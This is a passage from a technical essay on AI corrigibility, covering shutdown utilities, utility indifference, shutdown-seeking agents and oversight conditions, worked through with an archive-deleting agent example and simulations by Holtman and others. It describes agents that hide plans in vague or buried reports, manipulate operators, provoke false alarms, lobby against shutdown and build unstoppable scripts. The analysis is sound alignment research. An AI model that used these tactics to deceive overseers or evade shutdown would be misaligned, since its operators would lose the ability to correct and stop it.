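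One remedy is to include stopping among the options that people compare. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets raters reject all the answers and scores that choice 0, so a positive score means that an answer is better than no answer. People tolerate more flaws in some contexts than in others, so the zero marks what is acceptable for one prompt, not a fixed amount of benefit. It would still let the archive agent meaningfully compare a plan with stopping, provided the staff had noticed what the plan would delete.

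### The composite utility

Soares and colleagues consider a function that keeps task scores out of the decision to obey. In Nalisnick's notation, the composite utility Ū uses Û when the signal is on and two constants when it is off:

Ū(d1, on, d2) = Û(d1, on, d2)

Ū(d1, off, ⊥) = c+

Ū(d1, off, d2) = c−, for any d2 other than ⊥

The only condition is that c+ is larger than c−. After an off signal, the agent compares c+ with c− and shuts down, no matter how high a value Û assigns to the plan it has prepared. The zero point of Û no longer affects this choice.

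It does affect the first decision, which influences how likely the agent is to end up with Û or with c+. Let v(d1) be the highest Û available at D2 if the agent chose d1 and the signal is on. Because the agent obeys every off signal, its expected utility is:

E[Ū | d1] = p(on | d1) · v(d1) + p(off | d1) · c+

The constant c− no longer appears, because an agent that always obeys never receives it. Nalisnick warns that if c− is too small relative to c+, the agent will avoid being shut down. That doesn't follow in this simple model, but it can be true of an agent that expects to fail occasionally. Suppose c+ is 10, c− is −100, and the agent expects 5% of its attempts to shut down to fail. An off signal is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the severe penalty for disobedience makes the signal less attractive.

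### Why c+ can be too low or too high

Soares and colleagues prove that a badly chosen c+ gives the agent a reason to interfere with the signal. Their first theorem compares a default action, d₀, with a preventing action, d₋, which has a lower task score but makes an off signal less likely. Let χ be the cost of the preventing action and δ the amount by which it raises the chance of staying on:

χ = v(d₀) − v(d₋) > 0

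δ = p(on | d₋) − p(on | d₀) > 0

To find out which action the agent prefers, we subtract the expected utility of the default from that of the preventing action. Writing p(on | d₋) as p(on | d₀) + δ and collecting terms gives:

E[Ū | d₋] − E[Ū | d₀] = δ · (v(d₋) − c+) − p(on | d₀) · χ

The first term is the benefit of interfering. With extra probability δ, the agent gets v(d₋) instead of c+. The second is the price. With probability p(on | d₀), the human would have left the agent on anyway, and the agent has given up χ for nothing. The benefit exceeds the price exactly when c+ is below this threshold:

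ζ = v(d₋) − p(on | d₀) · χ / δ

This proves Theorem 1, which states that if c+ is low enough, the agent pays to prevent the signal.

Theorem 2 covers a provoking action, d₊, which also has a lower task score than the default but makes an off signal more likely. Let χ′ be its cost, v(d₀) − v(d₊), and let δ′ be the amount by which it raises the chance of an off signal. The same subtraction gives:

E[Ū | d₊] − E[Ū | d₀] = δ′ · (c+ − v(d₀)) − p(on | d₊) · χ′

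With extra probability δ′, the agent now gets c+ instead of v(d₀). With probability p(on | d₊), the provocation fails and the agent is left with the lower task score. Provoking the signal is worthwhile exactly when c+ is above:

ζ′ = v(d₀) + p(on | d₊) · χ′ / δ′

The theorems describe only a trade-off between task score and the chance of a signal, and don't define manipulation. An agent might take extra care to make a new program obey shutdown commands, which would reassure the people at the switch. Like manipulation, this lowers the task score and makes an off signal less likely, but nobody would object to it.

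Elliott Thornley's theorem about agents that prevent a shutdown button from being pressed has a counterpart. As Thorstad restates it, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button pressed will press it. So the difficulty doesn't arise only from the two constants in Ū.

### The archive agent with three constants

The archive agent can now use Ū instead of Û. The table gives the expected Ū of each first decision for three values of c+. It also gives the true utility to the company if the agent obeys every off signal.

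| First decision | c+ = 0 | c+ = 10 | c+ = 20 | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed files only | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Bulk deletion | 1 | 10 | 19 | −2 |
| Bulk deletion, vaguely reported | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 | −18 |
| False alarm | 0.01 | 9.91 | 19.81 | 0.01 |

With c+ at 0, the agent chooses the vague report. Unlike the plain Û-maximiser, this agent will obey an off signal, and would then lose the 9 points it expects from the deletion. It therefore gives up one point to make the signal unlikely. The company expects to lose 18, which is hardly better than the 20 it lost with the disobedient agent.

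With c+ at 10, the agent reports the bulk deletion openly and scores 10 whether or not staff stop it. Staff stop it nine times in ten, so the company's expected loss falls to 2. With c+ at 20, the agent sets off the false alarm to collect the 20 points for shutting down. The company loses nothing, but it gets almost no work done. The company is also lucky that the easiest way to provoke a shutdown is harmless. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent without access to its own shutdown button might do deliberate damage to make people press it.

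The formulas give two thresholds when openly reported bulk deletion is the default. For the vague report, χ is 1 and δ is 0.8, so ζ = 9 − 0.1 × 1 / 0.8 = 8.875. For the false alarm, χ′ is 9 and δ′ is 0.09, so ζ′ = 10 + 0.01 × 9 / 0.09 = 11. For values between 8.875 and 11, the agent has no reason to prevent or provoke the signal.

No value of c+ makes the agent choose the listed files. The vague report beats them by 4.5 points in every column, because both plans have the same chance of an off signal and Û scores the deletion higher. A well-chosen constant can stop the agent from interfering with the people who correct its mistakes, but it doesn't correct the mistake in Û.

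Soares and colleagues suggest setting c+ to the highest Û available when the signal is on, which is 10 here. This always works in the model because the lower threshold is below v(d₋), which is less than the default's score, and the upper threshold is never below the default's score. They add that c+ needs to be closer to this value when manipulation loses the agent few points. If the vague report lost it 0.1 points instead of 1, and adding an alarm to the bulk deletion lost it another 0.1, the window would shrink to between about 9.89 and 10.01.

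The window also depends on the Û scores and on how often staff leave the agent on. If the archive is twice as large and every Û score doubles, the window runs from 17.75 to 22. A c+ of 10 is then too low, because the vague report scores 17.2 and the open report scores 11. If the Û scores stay at their original values but less attentive staff leave the agent on after half of its open reports instead of a tenth, the window runs from 7.75 to about 10.18.

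*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a related issue in a small language model that learned to solve problems while being trained to abstain when unsure. A correct answer scored 1, abstaining scored 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. In one run, the penalty made answering worthwhile only if the model was right more than 75% of the time. Its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps, so answering became worth more than abstaining under the same scoring, and the model kept answering 94% of the problems.

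To set c+ correctly, a designer needs to know the best score the agent will be able to find. That is hard for the agents that matter most, because their plans may surprise everyone. A designer who knew that the best plan was a bulk deletion worth 10 could repair Û instead. Capping Û doesn't solve the problem. If the cap is 20 and the designer sets c+ to 20 for safety, the archive agent chooses the false alarm, because its best available plan scores only 10. Alternatively, the agent can calculate the right compensation for each first decision, which is the purpose of the correction term ψ.

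### Penalties for interfering

Another apparent solution is to leave c+ unchanged and subtract points for deceiving people, blocking the switch or building new agents without one. This can work in the archive. If c+ is 0 and the designer deducts 6 points for a vague report, that plan is worth only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The agent then chooses the listed files, the best of the four plans for the company.

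But the agent would still gain by preventing the off signal in a way the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose it can write a 400-page report in which every sentence is clear and true, but the scale of the deletion appears only on page 312. If the designer defined a vague report by its wording, the penalty doesn't apply. If this plan also has the same task score and the same chance of an off signal as the original vague report, it is worth 8.1 and the agent chooses it.

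Soares and colleagues object to penalties because a penalty for deception, for example, gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that fall outside the designer's definition of deception. They also object to the search itself, because even if it never finds anything, the designers have built a system that looks for ways to harm them. They compare such a system to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

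The *ShutdownMod* results show that a natural definition of non-compliance with shutdown can miss most cases. Agents in these tests could formally postpone or refuse a shutdown, so a designer might penalise those two responses. But postponements and refusals made up only 17% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified and 29% on Terminal-Bench 2. In most of the others, the agent just issued its next command. On the developer sessions, postponements and refusals made up 70.5%, so a designer who had tested only there would have thought the definition fairly good.

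Thorstad is more optimistic about agents that dislike tampering with the button. Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about the tampering itself, and Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an agent to care about the tampering. Thorstad replies that an agent needs special training only if it is otherwise inclined to resist. An agent that respects people's preferences already has a reason not to defy a request, much as a dog may want to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to.

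This is a fair reply to the claim that every capable agent will resist. It also suggests that a broad aversion learned from many examples could cover far more cases than a short list of forbidden acts. But a learned aversion would be one more approximate part of Û, and the archive agent, which has no respect for preferences, would still benefit from any gap in it.

### Agents that seek shutdown

As c+ increases, the task scores matter less. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose the extreme case of building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. People get useful work out of such an agent by blocking its access to shutdown until the work is done. For example, they could keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and give the agent access once it completes its tasks. An agent that cannot break the lock has to do the work. If it learns to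 hack, it can open the safe and switch itself off, and has no need to use its new ability on anything else.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages. First, shutdown is easier to specify than human welfare. A designer could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold and train the agent by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. But this definition covers only the end of the computation and doesn't specify how the agent should leave a half-finished building or a half-moved archive.

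The second advantage is that the agent has less reason to keep accumulating resources. An agent with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it can always improve its chances by making more. An agent with the goal of shutting down can't do anything further once it succeeds. It might still take precautions first, but Goldstein and Robinson expect it to do better by simply trying to shut down, since people might block a more elaborate plan.

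The third is that the goal acts as a tripwire, because an agent that develops a dangerous ability uses it to shut itself down. Martin and colleagues suggested this use of negative rewards in 2016. They noted that such a tripwire doesn't depend on a precise condition that the agent could evade, although the agent would need a safe way to destroy itself.

In the archive, staff could promise to shut the agent down once it has deleted the listed files. The agent gets 1 point for being shut down and 0 otherwise. If it prepares to delete the listed files, it is certain to get the point, either because staff stop it early or because it finishes. The expected score is 0.99 for the false alarm, 0.9 for openly reported bulk deletion and 0.1 for the vague report. The agent therefore chooses the listed files, even though nobody has scored storage or lost documents. But staff still have to decide whether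 the job is done, so the approximation has moved from the agent's utility function to the test they use. The agent would benefit equally from convincing them that the job is done when it isn't.

The margin over the false alarm is also only 0.01. If the agent prefers to be shut down sooner, so that a shutdown after finishing the job is worth only 0.95, the listed files are worth 0.955 and the agent prefers the false alarm. This is the main risk of the design, and Theorem 2 predicts it. An agent that wants to be shut down has a reason to alarm, annoy or threaten people until they shut it down.

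Goldstein and Robinson consider the risk manageable. If an agent that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures, people can shut it down, work out what went wrong and change its surroundings before they try again. They could also respond to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which cuts the agent's computing power until it can't do much but doesn't yet count as shut down, the state it is trying to reach. Doing the work would then get it there sooner. These replies are persuasive when the provocation is a disturbing picture, but much weaker if the first provocation does lasting harm, because people then learn how to fix the design only after the damage.

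Training could also give the agent a goal slightly different from the intended one. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that learns to value pressing the button and disables the shutdown mechanism so that it can keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake and stays on indefinitely to take more of them.

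*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a version in which the agent's primary goal is to shut down and its secondary goal, if it can't, is to help people. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an agent that breaks out of it finds a shutdown button. To catch an agent that could manipulate people, the designers might let it out of the inner sandbox if it solves a set of puzzles about human psychology. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating an actual person.

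Conitzer also lists assumptions that would guarantee that nobody ever builds a dangerous agent with this method. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. People must test an agent between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That agent must escape and press the button immediately, and people must then stop building stronger agents. The guarantee follows directly from these assumptions, but Conitzer calls them strong. The first requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, which is much like listing in advance every way that Û could go wrong. The last requires developers to stop when they may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on.

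Even a successful version wouldn't be fully corrigible. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They also accept that making an agent indifferent to the signal would avoid the manipulation problem. But they argue that developers could plausibly reward shutdown in training, whereas teaching an agent the exact balance between task and shutdown that indifference requires would be considerably harder.

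## Making the agent indifferent to shutdown

A constant score for obeying an off signal has to be close to the score of the agent's best plan, which the designer may not be able to predict. Utility indifference replaces the constant with an amount the agent calculates from its own expectations, so the agent expects the same utility whether people shut it down or leave it on.

### The correction term

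Let S be the shutdown utility, which scores what happens after an off signal. It can consist of the two constants c+ and c−, or it can also depend on the first decision, for example by giving a low score if the agent started another program that keeps running. The composite utility adds a correction term, ψ, to S:

Ū(d1, on, d2) = Û(d1, on, d2)

Ū(d1, off, d2) = S(d1, d2) + ψ(d1)

ψ(d1) = E[Û | d1, on] − E[S | d1, off]

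Soares and colleagues describe the two parts of ψ as a bonus and a penalty. The bonus adds the utility the agent would have expected if people had left it on, so it has no reason to prevent the signal. The penalty subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to provoke the signal either.

The agent still shuts down when told to. After an off signal, the first decision is in the past, so ψ adds the same amount to every option and can't change which one scores highest. The agent picks the option that scores highest under S, which is to shut down. This also keeps the definition from being circular. ψ depends on what the agent will do after an off signal, but the agent can work that out from S alone and then calculate ψ.

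For the first decision, we substitute ψ into the expected utility:

E[Ū | d1] = p(on | d1) · E[Û | d1, on] + p(off | d1) · (E[S | d1, off] + ψ(d1))

= p(on | d1) · E[Û | d1, on] + p(off | d1) · E[Û | d1, on]

= E[Û | d1, on]

The weights on the two signals have dropped out, so the agent won't give up any Û just to make one signal more likely. It makes its first decision like a Û-maximiser that is certain people will leave it on. As long as the signal carries no information about how well a plan will turn out, the agent chooses as if the switch did not exist.

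In a task with many steps, the agent needs a new correction for each possible sequence of events so far, because one calculated at the start can become wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. It can now expect more utility from continuing to run, so the old correction is too small and the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown.

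In the archive, suppose the designer sets c+ to 5:

| First decision | Ū with the signal on | ψ | Ū with the signal off | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed files only | 4 | −1 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Bulk deletion | 10 | 5 | 10 | −2 |
| Bulk deletion, vaguely reported | 9 | 4 | 9 | −18 |
| False alarm | 1 | −4 | 1 | 0.01 |

Changing c+ would change ψ by the opposite amount and leave both Ū columns unchanged. The agent compares 4, 10, 9 and 1 and chooses to delete in bulk and report it openly. Hiding the scale of the deletion would lose it a point and gain it nothing. The company's expected loss is 2, whereas an obedient agent that chose the listed files would earn it 3.6.

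A constant c+ of 10 gave the same result without a correction, but ψ adjusts automatically if the archive doubles in size. Indifference removes the agent's motive to hide its plan from the people who might stop it, but it does not change the error in Û.

### How the idea developed

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives people don't fully trust, and a person who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator in case the AI defects. A very capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes Armstrong's report as the first technical proposal for any part of the corrigibility problem. Armstrong's original correction was the highest expected utility available under the normal function minus the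 highest available under the shutdown function.

Changing what the agent believes could produce similar behaviour. An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent with ordinary beliefs will do the same if it gets a fixed payoff whenever the coin lands heads, because the bet then affects its payoff only if the coin lands tails. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that the two designs are equivalent for any event whose probability the agent can't influence. The LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* argues for changing the utility anyway. An agent with a false belief may discover that people tampered with its beliefs, and since it still prefers one outcome to the other, it may try to change the belief back.

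Later work applied indifference to changes of goal as well as shutdown. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate what they are taught. Soares and colleagues adapted the correction to the three-step model the same year. Armstrong and O'Rourke then described a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot gives everybody a wristband. If a corrective reward cancels what the robot expects to earn from drinks when its task changes, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

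They also describe doing without compensation by basing the drinks reward on whether the customer *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot can't influence that fact, so it has no reason to try. But this is a poor model for an off switch, because people then couldn't control the agent with the signal they actually send.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) extended the correction to tasks with many steps and tested it in a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining capacity on lobbying people to press a button earlier or later. Pressing the button signals that people no longer want petrol cars. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, and an electric car is always worth 1. If the agent doesn't lobby,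 people press the button at the end of the sixth step.

Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. With Holtman's correction, it built petrol cars for six steps, never lobbied, and switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button. This held at every level of lobbying power in the comparison, from a fifth of a step of delay per attempt to five steps.

### When the correction is wrong

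All of this requires ψ to be exact. If it is too high by an amount e, the agent receives that extra amount whenever the signal is off:

E[Ū | d1] = E[Û | d1, on] + p(off | d1) · e

The probability of an off signal matters again. A negative e penalizes the agent for being shut down, and a positive e rewards it.

Suppose the error, e, is the same for all four plans in the archive example. Openly reported bulk deletion is then worth 10 + 0.9e and the vaguely reported version 9 + 0.1e. If e is below −1.25, the vague report wins and the company's expected loss rises from 2 to 18. A positive error must be much larger to change the agent's choice, because the false alarm is worth 1 + 0.99e and overtakes open bulk deletion only when e exceeds 100. This asymmetry comes from the numbers in the example. Compared with open bulk deletion, the false alarm loses nine points of Û and makes an off signal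 only slightly more likely, while the vague report loses one point and makes the signal much less likely. In general, the smallest errors are enough to change the agent's choice when the agent can greatly change the signal's probability while giving up little Û.

An error can arise even when the designer's figures are more accurate than the agent's. Suppose the agent expects open bulk deletion to score 10 and the vague version 9, but an engineer knows that half the old files are already compressed and that the true scores are 8 and 7. If the engineer sets ψ from the true scores, e is −2 and the agent writes the vague report. The correction has to match what the agent expects, including its mistakes. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise require designers to calculate every indifference method in the agent's own model of the world.

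In Holtman's factory, raising the value of an electric car after the button press can stop the lobbying without a correction term, but the value must be precise. The agent didn't lobby when the value was exactly 2, but it lobbied to delay the press at 1.5 and to bring it forward at 2.5. An agent that calculates its own correction doesn't need this tuning, but a systematic error in the correction can also cause lobbying. When Holtman multiplied the correction by 0.9 in a version of the factory where the agent could also build a second assembly line, the agent spent two steps lobbying for delay.

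The archive agent would still be open about its plan despite that error. With c+ at 0 and ψ at 90% of its proper value, open bulk deletion scores 9.1 and the vague version scores 8.91. With ψ at 85%, the scores are 8.65 and 8.865, so the agent hides its plan.

### Managing the news

Even an exact ψ can make the agent interfere with the signal. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets a Û of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected Û is 5. It could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent would then keep running only after heads, so its expected Û *given that the signal is on* would be 10, and the indifferent agent therefore builds the arm.

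The arm doesn't affect the coin. Half the time the coin lands tails and the agent shuts down, but ψ then gives the agent 10, as if the coin had landed heads. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

The same strategy works at much longer odds. Suppose the archive agent can test an experimental compression program that has a 1% chance of working. The agent can free enough space to score 50 if the program works, and none if it fails. The agent first sets up an alert that makes staff signal shutdown whenever the test fails. If staff don't signal shutdown, the program must have worked, so the plan scores 50 instead of the 0.5 it would score without the alert. It therefore beats bulk deletion, even though it gets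 the agent shut down 99% of the time.

An agent that can't reach its shutdown button might provoke people into pressing it after bad news. It also has a reason to stop people from pressing the button after good news. Staff most need the button when the agent finds something that Û scores very highly. If they tend to object in those cases, the agent gains by making them less likely to do so.

The problem comes from the conditional expectation E[Û | d1, on], and other designs that use conditional expectations have it too. Arbital describes an agent that gives a fixed weight of 0.75 to its expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button, and 0.25 to its expected shutdown utility given that somebody does. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if it hits. The asteroid then misses in every case where nobody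 presses the button, so the agent behaves as if its commitment could deflect asteroids.

Conditioning also fails when the agent is certain that an off signal is coming, because E[Û | d1, on] then conditions on an event with probability zero and is undefined. In Holtman's factory, the agent can often predict the button press with certainty. When Holtman set the undefined value to zero, the agent lobbied again.

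Holtman's own correction avoids both problems because the agent calculates it only when the button is pressed, based on what it could have earned from its actual situation if it had carried on. After tails, that amount is 0, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm. Holtman tested this with a gamble that doubled one step's production if it succeeded. If it failed, that step produced nothing and an arm pressed the button. An agent with the conditional correction took the gamble even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent refused it below 50% and accepted it above 50%. The arm still pressed the button after a loss, because the agent is indifferent to the press.

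Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed replacing conditioning with a causal intervention. Instead of asking what the world is probably like given that the signal is on, the agent imagines someone setting the signal to on and leaving everything before it unchanged. The usual notation is do(on). In the version that Carey and Everitt analyse, called causal indifference, the agent maximises:

E[Û | do(on)] + E[S | do(off)]

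Setting the signal to on doesn't change how the coin landed, so the first term is 5 with or without the arm. Arbital's entry suggests that this design could create a problem of its own, because an agent that ignores the real connection between the signal and other events may end up treating the actual world as extremely unlikely.

### Systems that keep running

Suppose an agent is writing the software that will control heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra work, it can make the machines stop safely when people press the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that the indifferent agent won't do this work. Given two options for its first decision, the agent always takes the one that is better under Û, however small the advantage and however much worse that option is under the shutdown utility (Theorem 6).

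Suppose the agent in the archive example writes a script to carry out the deletion on other servers. An unstoppable script scores 10 under Û, and a stoppable one scores 9.99 because it takes longer to write. S is −1,000 if the agent shuts down while an unstoppable script keeps deleting files, and 0 if everything stops. For the unstoppable script, the correction ψ is then 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so after an off signal the agent receives −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. With the stoppable script, it receives 9.99. The agent therefore prefers the unstoppable script, because ψ cancels the penalty in S, however large it is.

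Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein raised a related objection to Armstrong's original correction, which also subtracts the shutdown utility. Arbital generalizes this objection into a warning to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's 2015 version avoids the problem with successor systems but still leads the agent to take bad gambles.

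Holtman found an odder consequence of the minus sign in the factory agent's correction, which subtracts an estimate of what a pure shutdown agent would earn in the agent's place. In some simulated worlds, the agent can build a device that detects a pure shutdown agent and sabotages its electric-car production. The device never goes off, because the real agent never becomes a pure shutdown agent, but it lowers the estimate and so raises the correction. The agent then lobbies to have the button pressed sooner. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and revised the correction to prevent it.

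Holtman also argues that part of the negative result of Soares and colleagues comes from their model, in which nothing in the world can change the agent's utility function. In Holtman's model, the function is stored in the world and can change. As long as there is some chance of a button press, the agent protects the shutdown part of its function as well as the task part. It can still be bribed, however. In one simulation, the agent gave up its correction in return for six extra petrol cars, though a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its function raised the number of cars needed to 5,006.

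An agent that protects its own function won't necessarily build other systems that stop. When Holtman offered the agent a second assembly line run by a sub-agent, it had no preference between a version that responded to a stop signal and an equally expensive one that didn't. Holtman therefore added another penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever a shutdown agent couldn't achieve some minimum level of shutdown utility. The penalty counts equally in the agent's utility before a press and in the compensation it gets afterwards, so it gives the agent no reason to affect the timing of the press. With the penalty, the agent chose the stoppable version. But S in the factory counts only finished cars, so a sub-agent that kept making petrol engines after the press would escape the penalty.

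Causal indifference never subtracts S, so it gives the agent no refund. In the archive example, the unstoppable script scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, and the stoppable one scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99.

The two failures have separate causes, conditioning and subtraction, and the proposals differ in which of them they remove:

| Proposal | Manages the news | Pays to keep other systems stoppable |
|---|---|---|
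| ψ in the three-step model | Yes | No |
| Fixed weights | Yes | Yes |
| Holtman's correction alone | No | No |
| Holtman's correction with the penalty | No | Yes, for systems that S covers |
| Causal indifference | No | Yes |

A partial refund is another possibility. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent neither gains nor loses by deleting an exact corrective reward, so they suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward. If the archive's ψ refunded only 99% of S, the unstoppable script would lose 10 points after an off signal, and the agent would choose the stoppable one. However, the missing 1% is a deliberate error in ψ, with the same effect as other errors. An agent already running an unstoppable script would expect to lose 10 points by being shut down, so it would have a reason to prevent the signal.

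### Obedience, vigilance and caution

None of the designs in the table gives the agent a reason to keep people informed. The archive agent reports its bulk deletion openly because a vague report would lose it a point. If a vague report were quicker to write and gained a point instead, every one of these agents would write it, and the company would expect to lose 18. Carey and Everitt construct a similar case, in which the agent earns extra task reward by manipulating the operator. Under both ψ and causal indifference, the agent does so, and the operator's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 under immediate shutdown. In Holtman's factory, the agent chose to press or disable the button if doing so increased that step's production by 1%. Holtman's remedy is to make tampering require a lot of physical resources.

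An indifferent agent therefore protects the company only if people notice its mistakes. Carey and Everitt state what is needed in three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human signalled shutdown, the agent and any systems it had created would certainly shut down.
- Vigilance: the human signals shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent proceed has lower expected U than shutting it down.
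- Caution: the expected U of shutting the agent down is at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral result.

Together, these guarantee that the user does no worse than with shutdown, and so no worse than neutral. Consider everything the human might see before deciding on the signal. In some cases, proceeding would be worse than shutdown. A vigilant human then signals, an obedient agent stops, and the user gets the value of shutdown. In all other cases, proceeding is at least as good as shutdown, so the user loses nothing if the agent goes on. Averaging over both kinds of case gives:

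E[U] ≥ E[U if the agent shuts down] ≥ 0

The first inequality follows from obedience and vigilance, and the second is the caution condition. The proof uses the true U, but nobody has to write it down. The guarantee holds however bad the approximation Û is, because the proof doesn't use it.

Vigilance demands a lot of the human. The archive agent is obedient and cautious, but the company still expects to lose 2 because staff miss the open bulk deletion one time in ten. If they caught it every time, the company would get 0. A person who always signals shutdown is perfectly vigilant, so signalling too often doesn't break the guarantee. A vague report doesn't excuse a missed signal, because Carey and Everitt calculate the expected U from the agent's actual policy. Staff who approve a disastrous plan because its description sounded harmless have failed to be vigilant, even if nobody could blame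 them. Vigilance is thus partly the agent's responsibility, and Carey and Everitt write of an agent that *ensures* it.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meets the first two requirements exactly when it never leaves people worse off than shutdown would, however their values and behaviour change, as long as they stay vigilant. The requirements are strict because if the agent would disobey in some situation that never normally arises, a possible change in people's values would make that situation both occur and cause harm.

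Their Proposition 16 lists what ψ needs in order to produce such an agent:

1. Every first decision that maximises expected Û, given that the signal is on, ensures vigilance.
2. After every such decision, the agent can still shut down completely, including any systems it has created.
3. Both signals have some chance of occurring, whatever the agent does.
4. Shutdown is never harmful on average, whatever the agent does.

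If all four requirements hold and S penalizes a failure to shut down heavily enough, the indifferent agent satisfies the three conditions, except that its obedience is guaranteed only in situations that actually arise. The archive fails only the first requirement, and the unstoppable script fails the second. For causal indifference, Carey and Everitt drop the third requirement and weaken the second to require only that *some* policy be obedient. The agent then obeys in all situations.

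The proof depends mainly on the first requirement, which is an assumption about Û. It requires that an agent that pursues only Û, and is certain that nobody will stop it, happens to leave people able to catch every serious mistake. A designer who doesn't know where Û is wrong will find this hard to check. Carey and Everitt suggest ways to help people stay vigilant, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, training agents to spell out the consequences of what they propose, and tools that look inside the model for lying. Each could lower the one-in-ten failure rate in the archive, but the proof requires that there be no failures.

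### Which circumstances call for shutdown

Thorstad questions whether an agent needs to shut down on request in every situation. His 2026 reassessment defines the problem relative to a set of circumstances, C. The agent should shut down on request in C, should not try to prevent such requests in C, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. In arguments about existential risk, C contains only the situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. If a model skips a shutdown script while solving harmless maths problems, that is weak evidence of what it would do in those situations.

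Thorstad also drops the usual requirement that the agent must not cause shutdown requests, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe should encourage people to stop it. This is a fair criticism of indifference. An indifferent agent gains nothing from an off signal, so it won't warn staff about a flaw in its plan if doing so would lower Û by even 0.01 points.

His other objection is to the "safety tax", the performance lost by making a design safer. His example is a method that Carissa Cullen and colleagues use to train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In a small grid world, an agent can collect coins for two steps, or press a button that extends the game to five steps and collect more. The trained agents choose between the two lengths at random, and would continue to do so however many coins the longer game offered. Indifference similarly reduces performance.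 In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent spent the last step before the shutdown button was pressed upgrading its petrol line, although it could predict the press exactly and would never use the upgrade.

Whether the tax is worthwhile depends on how broadly we define C. If C contains only existential catastrophes, an agent that ignores staff and deletes a company's archive meets Thorstad's definition, so a company would want a broader C. Somebody also has to decide whether a given situation belongs to C. If the archive agent decides, it will use Û, which scores the bulk deletion at 10 and includes no harm from it. If C covers every off signal from authorised staff, the agent only has to recognise the signal, but it will also stop on the one occasion in ten when staff object to deleting the listed files, which loses the company 0.4.

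## Estimating outcomes the agent never produces

An agent that obeys every off signal never finds out what would have happened if it had carried on. That outcome is off-policy, because the agent's current policy never makes the choice that leads to it, but the agent may still need a value for it. The correction term ψ, for example, depends on an estimate of what the agent would have earned if people had left it on.

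### Rare, unchosen and unrecorded outcomes

Some outcomes are rare but do occur. Staff leave the archive agent on after one in ten openly reported bulk deletions and after one in a hundred false alarms. A thousand attempts at each would give about 100 completed deletions and 10 completed tidy-ups. Averages from so few cases are noisy, but more attempts improve them. One standard correction divides each observation by its probability, so every completed job after a false alarm counts 100 times and a single odd result can change the estimate a lot. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) points out that methods that pick the action with the best estimate need enough data on every action they consider, or their guarantees may be too weak to be useful.

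Other outcomes never occur under the agent's own policy but appear in records of what others did. The archive agent always stops when told to, but the company may have logs of contractors who carried on after an objection. Off-policy methods estimate the value of one policy from the records of another. They require overlap, which means that the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same circumstances. Even with overlap, the records can mislead. A contractor who ignored an objection may have had good reason to think it was mistaken, so carrying on could look better in the logs than it would be for an agent that ignored every objection.

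If no record covers an outcome, more data of the same kind doesn't help estimate it. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes weak overlap, which makes estimates noisier, from missing overlap, which biases them. A common remedy is to drop the cases without data, but *DOLCE* (2025) notes that this is no use to someone who wants to know about those cases.

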